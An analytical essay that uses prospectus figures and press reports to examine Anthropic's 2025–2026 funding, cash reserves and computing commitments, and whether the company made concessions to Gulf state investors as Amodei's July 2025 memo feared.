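In his July 2025 memo, Amodei predicted that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without Gulf capital, and that it could take the money and "hold firm" if investors asked for concessions. The prospectus and the later funding rounds provide good evidence on whether Anthropic needed the money. There is less evidence on whether it made concessions, because companies rarely announce what they have refused.

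### Anthropic's finances at three dates

When Amodei wrote the memo, Anthropic's latest funding round had raised $3.5 billion. Its listing sixteen months later raised more than thirty times as much.

| | July 2025 | February 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest valuation | $61.5 billion (set in March) | $380 billion | about $1.5 trillion |
| Latest share sale | $3.5 billion | $30 billion | $119.5 billion, including the private placement |
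| Run-rate revenue | a little over $5 billion by September | $14 billion | $81 billion |
| Cash and short-term investments | not published | roughly $55 billion after the round | roughly $240 billion after the listing |
| Computing commitments | not published | at least $30 billion, to Microsoft | about $900 billion |

Both cash figures are estimates that assume no other large amounts came in or went out. Anthropic held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Subtracting the $65 billion from Series H and a few billion that the business generated leaves roughly $55 billion for February. Zinner reports that Anthropic kept about $117 billion from the listing, and adding that to the June figure gives roughly $240 billion for November.

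Anthropic's run-rate revenue was $81 billion on 31 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO is about six times oversubscribed, say sources* (2026). Ten months earlier it was $9 billion, according to The News International's *Anthropic hires 8 for Asia-Pacific data center expansion* (2026).

Revenue actually received grew as sharply, from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Tully. *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) puts revenue for the first three quarters of 2026 at $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $16.8 billion. Revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, but growth slowed to 45 per cent in the third. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models had lost some ground to competitors.

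Computing is Anthropic's largest expense. In the last quarter of 2025, the company collected less than 70 cents in revenue for every dollar it spent on computing infrastructure, according to Tully's figures. It therefore went into Series G without enough revenue to cover its computing costs, and it needed investors' money. By the second quarter of 2026, it collected more than two dollars for every dollar it spent on computing.

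The prospectus also shows a loss of $80 billion for the first half of 2026, but most of it involved no cash. Anthropic had borrowed by issuing notes that convert into shares. The notes rose in value with the company, and accounting rules counted the increase as a loss. Tully calculates a profit of $1.62 billion after excluding that loss and other non-cash items, such as employees' share awards. *Anthropic IPO orders hit nearly 7 times shares on offer* (Pereira, 2026) reports an operating loss of $567 million for a later quarter, so Anthropic was close to breaking even but not yet reliably profitable.

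### How much of the money Anthropic had spent

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as showing that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion left. Tully's figure for the money left is $9 billion lower. Mowshowitz may be counting investments that take longer to turn into cash, though that is a guess. Anthropic had used 7 per cent of what it had raised by Mowshowitz's figures, and about 13 per cent by Tully's.

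Either way, Anthropic still had most of the investors' money. Williams notes that only two companies outside banking, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, had larger cash reserves at the end of June. Anthropic's total spending since 2021 was far more than $10 billion or $19 billion, but customers had paid for most of it.

The figures also give a rough idea of what would have happened without the two big rounds of 2026. If all the money from both had arrived by the end of June, Anthropic would have had

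122 − 65 − 30 = $27 billion

without them. It could have paid its bills for those six months with no Series G at all.

That calculation slightly understates the case for raising the money, because cash can be useful before anyone spends it. Tully counts seven computing contracts worth $630 billion. Anthropic cannot cancel 70 per cent of that amount and must pay it whether or not it uses the capacity. A supplier that builds a data centre for one tenant will want to know that the tenant can pay for years, so a company with $27 billion in the bank would probably have got less capacity or worse terms.

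Mowshowitz gives a higher figure for computing commitments, about $800 billion, and Zinner takes one of roughly $900 billion from the final prospectus. The three counts probably don't cover the same contracts. Anthropic also kept signing new ones, such as a six-year, $45 billion deal with the data centre company Nscale that Kobie (2026) described in *Reports* in August.

Anthropic needed a great deal of capital to compete for computing power, but whether it needed Gulf money depends on how much of the total came from the Gulf.

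### What the state investors bought after February

All four state-owned investors from Series G invested again in Series H. Anthropic named three of them in its announcement, and Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* reports that QIA also joined.

| Investor | Series F | Series G | Series H | Listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIC | Named | Lead | Co-lead | Said it would stay invested |
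| Temasek | Not named | Named | Named | No known purchase |
| MGX | Not named | Co-lead | Named | Bought more |
| QIA | Named | Named | Joined, according to Zawya | No known purchase |

Varghese's source for MGX's purchase at the listing is a Bloomberg report. MGX said the money it put into Series H would expand computing capacity for Claude and support research on safety and interpretability (working out how models produce their answers). Anthropic's announcement used much the same wording, and MGX's statement is ordinary publicity that shows little about what it wanted.

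MGX's reported profit limits how much it could have paid for its shares in each round. If MGX counts the shares that Mubadala bought from FTX as its own, it made about $4.3 billion on everything it bought later. To make that much from one round alone, it would have needed to buy about $1.6 billion of Series G shares (5 per cent of the round) or $6.6 billion of Series H shares (10 per cent). It bought in both, so the true percentages are lower. If the reported profit excludes Mubadala's shares, the limit for Series G rises to 24 per cent, though such a large purchase is unlikely.

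QIA's part is harder to estimate. Suppose that it paid as much as Coatue did in Series G, $2.5 billion, which would be surprising for an investor that neither led nor co-led the round. With $1.6 billion from MGX, the two Gulf funds would then have supplied

(2.5 + 1.6) ÷ 30 ≈ 14 per cent.

Even on that generous assumption, Anthropic would have raised about $26 billion without them.

Losing two bidders might also have lowered the price. If the remaining investors had supplied the full $30 billion but valued the existing company 5 per cent lower, at $332.5 billion, they would have received 8.3 per cent of Anthropic instead of 7.9 per cent. Existing shareholders would have been slightly worse off, but the company would have had the same cash.

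### What Amodei could have known in 2025

The memo should be judged by what people knew at the time, not by money that nobody knew was coming. In the spring of 2025 Anthropic was well behind OpenAI, which raised $40 billion in the same month that Anthropic raised $3.5 billion. Some of Anthropic's backers thought they were taking a strange risk. Faisal writes that the venture firm Notable Capital had never in its 25 years invested at a valuation as high as $61.5 billion, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a strong model that made American laboratories look less secure.

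On that evidence, it was reasonable to expect Anthropic to need very large investors, and the Gulf funds were an obvious place to look. But there was also some evidence against this, because within days of the memo's leak the press reported talks at a valuation of $150 billion or more. Anthropic's leaders presumably had some idea of this investor demand when Amodei wrote the memo.

The case weakened over the next seven months. In September 2025 Anthropic raised $13 billion, and only one of the 22 investors it named was from the Gulf. Amodei met MGX the following month. By December he thought it was perhaps "the most likely world" that Anthropic's revenue would pass OpenAI's within a year, according to Fortune (2026).

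Two days before Anthropic announced its Series G, Bloomberg was still describing it as a $20 billion round. Anthropic raised $30 billion. Some of the difference may be money that Microsoft and Nvidia had already promised, but the round does not seem to have lacked investors.

So Anthropic took on its most controversial investor after the original argument for doing so had weakened considerably. The best defence is that Gulf money was a kind of insurance. Anthropic has to order computing long before it knows whether customers will pay for it, which one investor described to Semafor as "a very delicate dance" between growing too fast and going bankrupt. It therefore has good reason to raise more than it expects to need. But if other investors were supplying about nine-tenths of the money, the Gulf's share added only a little safety.

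Demand was larger still at the listing, where Pereira reports orders for nearly seven times the shares on offer, more than SpaceX had attracted at the same stage. *Anthropic’s IPO Drew Nearly $500 Billion in Orders* (Ehsan, 2026) warns that such orders are not binding and that investors pad them because they expect to receive only part of what they ask for. Demand also depended on the price. In late October Tully expected a valuation of $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion, and Anthropic settled for about $1.5 trillion. Still, even if four-fifths of the orders were padding, the rest would have more than covered the $81 billion offering.

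Amodei's prediction was therefore defensible in July 2025, doubtful by February 2026, and probably wrong in hindsight. Anthropic did need enormous sums to stay at the frontier, but it raised most of the money from American funds, technology companies and, in November, the public.

### Signs that would count as giving way

Four developments would suggest that the Gulf investment had not stayed "purely financial", as Amodei said it must:

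- It trains models in the Gulf or rents large data centres there.
- It drops or softens its positions on exporting chips.
- It gives Gulf governments better access to Claude than ordinary customers get.
- It gives a Gulf investor a seat on its board, or the right to send an observer.

Taking Gulf money does not itself belong on the list, since Amodei announced that he would seek it.

### Data centres and training

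Anthropic is not known to have trained a model in the Gulf or rented a data centre there. In May 2026 it announced agreements to get up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon and another five from Google and Broadcom, and to use SpaceX's Colossus 1 and 2 data centres. The News International reports that in June Anthropic was hiring people to find computing capacity in Australia and Japan.

This is some evidence of firmness, because Gulf states were actively looking for companies to host. *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* (2026), from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, reports that Silicon Valley was considering moving some computing abroad and that Saudi Arabia and the UAE hoped to attract it. The offer was more attractive because American voters were turning against new data centres at home. OpenAI already had its Stargate project in Abu Dhabi.

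But companies also had a good security reason to avoid the Gulf, since Iran had attacked several data centres there. Oracle was opening more there anyway, though Nagraj (2026) reports in *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* that it was wary of saying where. A company might avoid the region because of missiles without objecting to its governments. Anthropic has not said which reason mattered more to it.

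Outsiders also cannot fully check where Anthropic's models run. The company rents much of its computing from providers with data centres in many countries, and it does not publish a list of the buildings it uses. Amazon, its main cloud provider, has sites in the UAE and Bahrain. Anthropic would find it hard to hide a huge training cluster in either country, but it could much more easily answer some customers' questions from an existing building without anyone noticing. That would be a much smaller step than the one Amodei warned about.

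Singapore's GIC is more closely involved in Anthropic's data centres than any other state investor. In August 2026 GIC and the Australian financial group Macquarie agreed to own and fund new data centres for Anthropic in the United States, according to *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* (Dina, 2026). Anthropic will pay rent, so GIC is becoming its landlord as well as one of its largest investors. GIC's involvement no longer fits the memo's description of a "purely financial" investment.

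The danger is smaller than it would be in Abu Dhabi because the buildings are in the United States. Singapore's government could not seize them or send in its own technicians, and an American court would settle any dispute over the lease. Macquarie also shares the ownership. But a landlord has bargaining power that a small shareholder lacks, so if the concern is dependence on any foreign government, this deal matters more than MGX's votes.

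MGX has a weaker link of the same sort. It owns shares in SpaceX, which leases computing to Anthropic and other customers. In October, MGX's directors noted that SpaceX's revenue from this leasing was growing faster. MGX therefore profits a little from Anthropic's payments, but Elon Musk controls SpaceX, so Abu Dhabi gains hardly any say.

### Chip exports and the May 2026 policy paper

Anthropic's fullest statement on chips since the Series G is its May 2026 policy paper on who would lead in AI in 2028. The paper calls on Washington to keep advanced chips and American models out of Chinese hands, and shows no softening towards China. But it is a poor test of whether Gulf investors influenced Anthropic, because stricter rules for China would not obviously hurt Abu Dhabi, which had already given up much of its Chinese technology to satisfy Washington. Stricter rules might help Abu Dhabi by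 making the Gulf's own access to American chips more valuable.

A better test is whether Anthropic still opposed sending large numbers of chips to the Gulf. The paper doesn't mention the UAE, but this is ambiguous evidence because Anthropic was already concentrating on China before MGX invested. Still, US policy on chip sales to the UAE was changing, and two months after the paper came out, the Commerce Department made it easier for Emirati companies to buy chips. The paper could naturally have repeated Anthropic's earlier warning about large Gulf data centres.

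Amodei's position on Gulf data centres became milder between the July 2025 memo and his January 2026 essay. During that time, QIA became a shareholder and Amodei met MGX, which co-led the Series G in February 2026.

The order of events fits what Amodei had said about soft power, and it is the nearest thing to a concession in the public record, but there are other explanations. The Commerce Department had approved 35,000 advanced chips for G42 in November 2025, so the policy Anthropic had fought was already taking effect. Amodei may also have changed his mind, since his argument that American control makes a foreign data centre safer is reasonable. Outsiders cannot separate these causes.

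### Access to Claude and seats on the board

The evidence on access is the weakest. The Intercept found that G42 and MGX had set up Claude accounts for their staff, but thousands of companies have done the same. Special treatment would mean something like early use of new models, looser rules on surveillance, or a copy of a model running in a government's own data centre, and the account records could not show any of these.

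The US government also limits what Anthropic can offer. Anthropic could not lawfully have given a Gulf ministry early access to two new Claude models while the Commerce Department's June 2026 order on them was in effect.

Board seats are the only item on the list with a fairly clear answer. No Gulf investor is known to have had a seat or an observer, and the votes of the founders and the trust now make it very hard for one to be elected to the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, meaning that one person or group holds more than half the votes for directors.

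Anthropic deserves only a little credit for this result. An investor with 1 or 2 per cent of a company seldom gets a board seat, and MGX may never have asked for one. Refusing a seat to a fund that had offered a third of the round would have been much stronger evidence that Anthropic kept its limits.

### How hard it was to hold firm

The record shows no clear concession to a Gulf government, though one change of tone might have been a concession. There is also no known case of Anthropic refusing a request. This is too little evidence to tell whether Amodei kept his promise when asked to break it or was never asked.

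Anthropic's access to other money makes its seventeen months without an obvious concession even weaker evidence of how it would behave if it were short of cash. Amodei had worried that the hope of more Gulf capital would give the investors soft power. That hope was much weaker by February 2026 than he had expected, and by November it hardly mattered. Anthropic could have turned down a demand from MGX and replaced the money within days.

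Anthropic could be short of cash again. It can easily pay the roughly $70.7 billion of commitments that falls due in the year after September 2026, but paying the rest depends on growth. Williams thinks annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and says the company could struggle if demand for its products is close to its limit.

A simple example gives an idea of the scale. Suppose that the $900 billion fell due evenly over six years, the length of the Nscale contract, so that Anthropic owed $150 billion a year. Suppose too that revenue stopped growing at $81 billion a year and that all of it went on computing. The annual shortfall would be $69 billion, and reserves of $240 billion would last

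240 ÷ 69 ≈ 3.5 years.

They would run out sooner in practice, because Anthropic also has to pay its staff. But the real commitments probably stretch over more than six years, and Anthropic could renegotiate some of them. It can still draw up to $10 billion from Google and $2.5 billion from AMD under earlier agreements, on conditions that Zinner describes.

A company in that position would find it hard to sell new shares to the public, because its share price would already have fallen. It would have to look for a few very rich investors willing to take a risk, as it did in 2025. If a Gulf fund then offered $50 billion and asked for a training cluster in Abu Dhabi in return, the fund would have far more bargaining power than MGX had in Series G.
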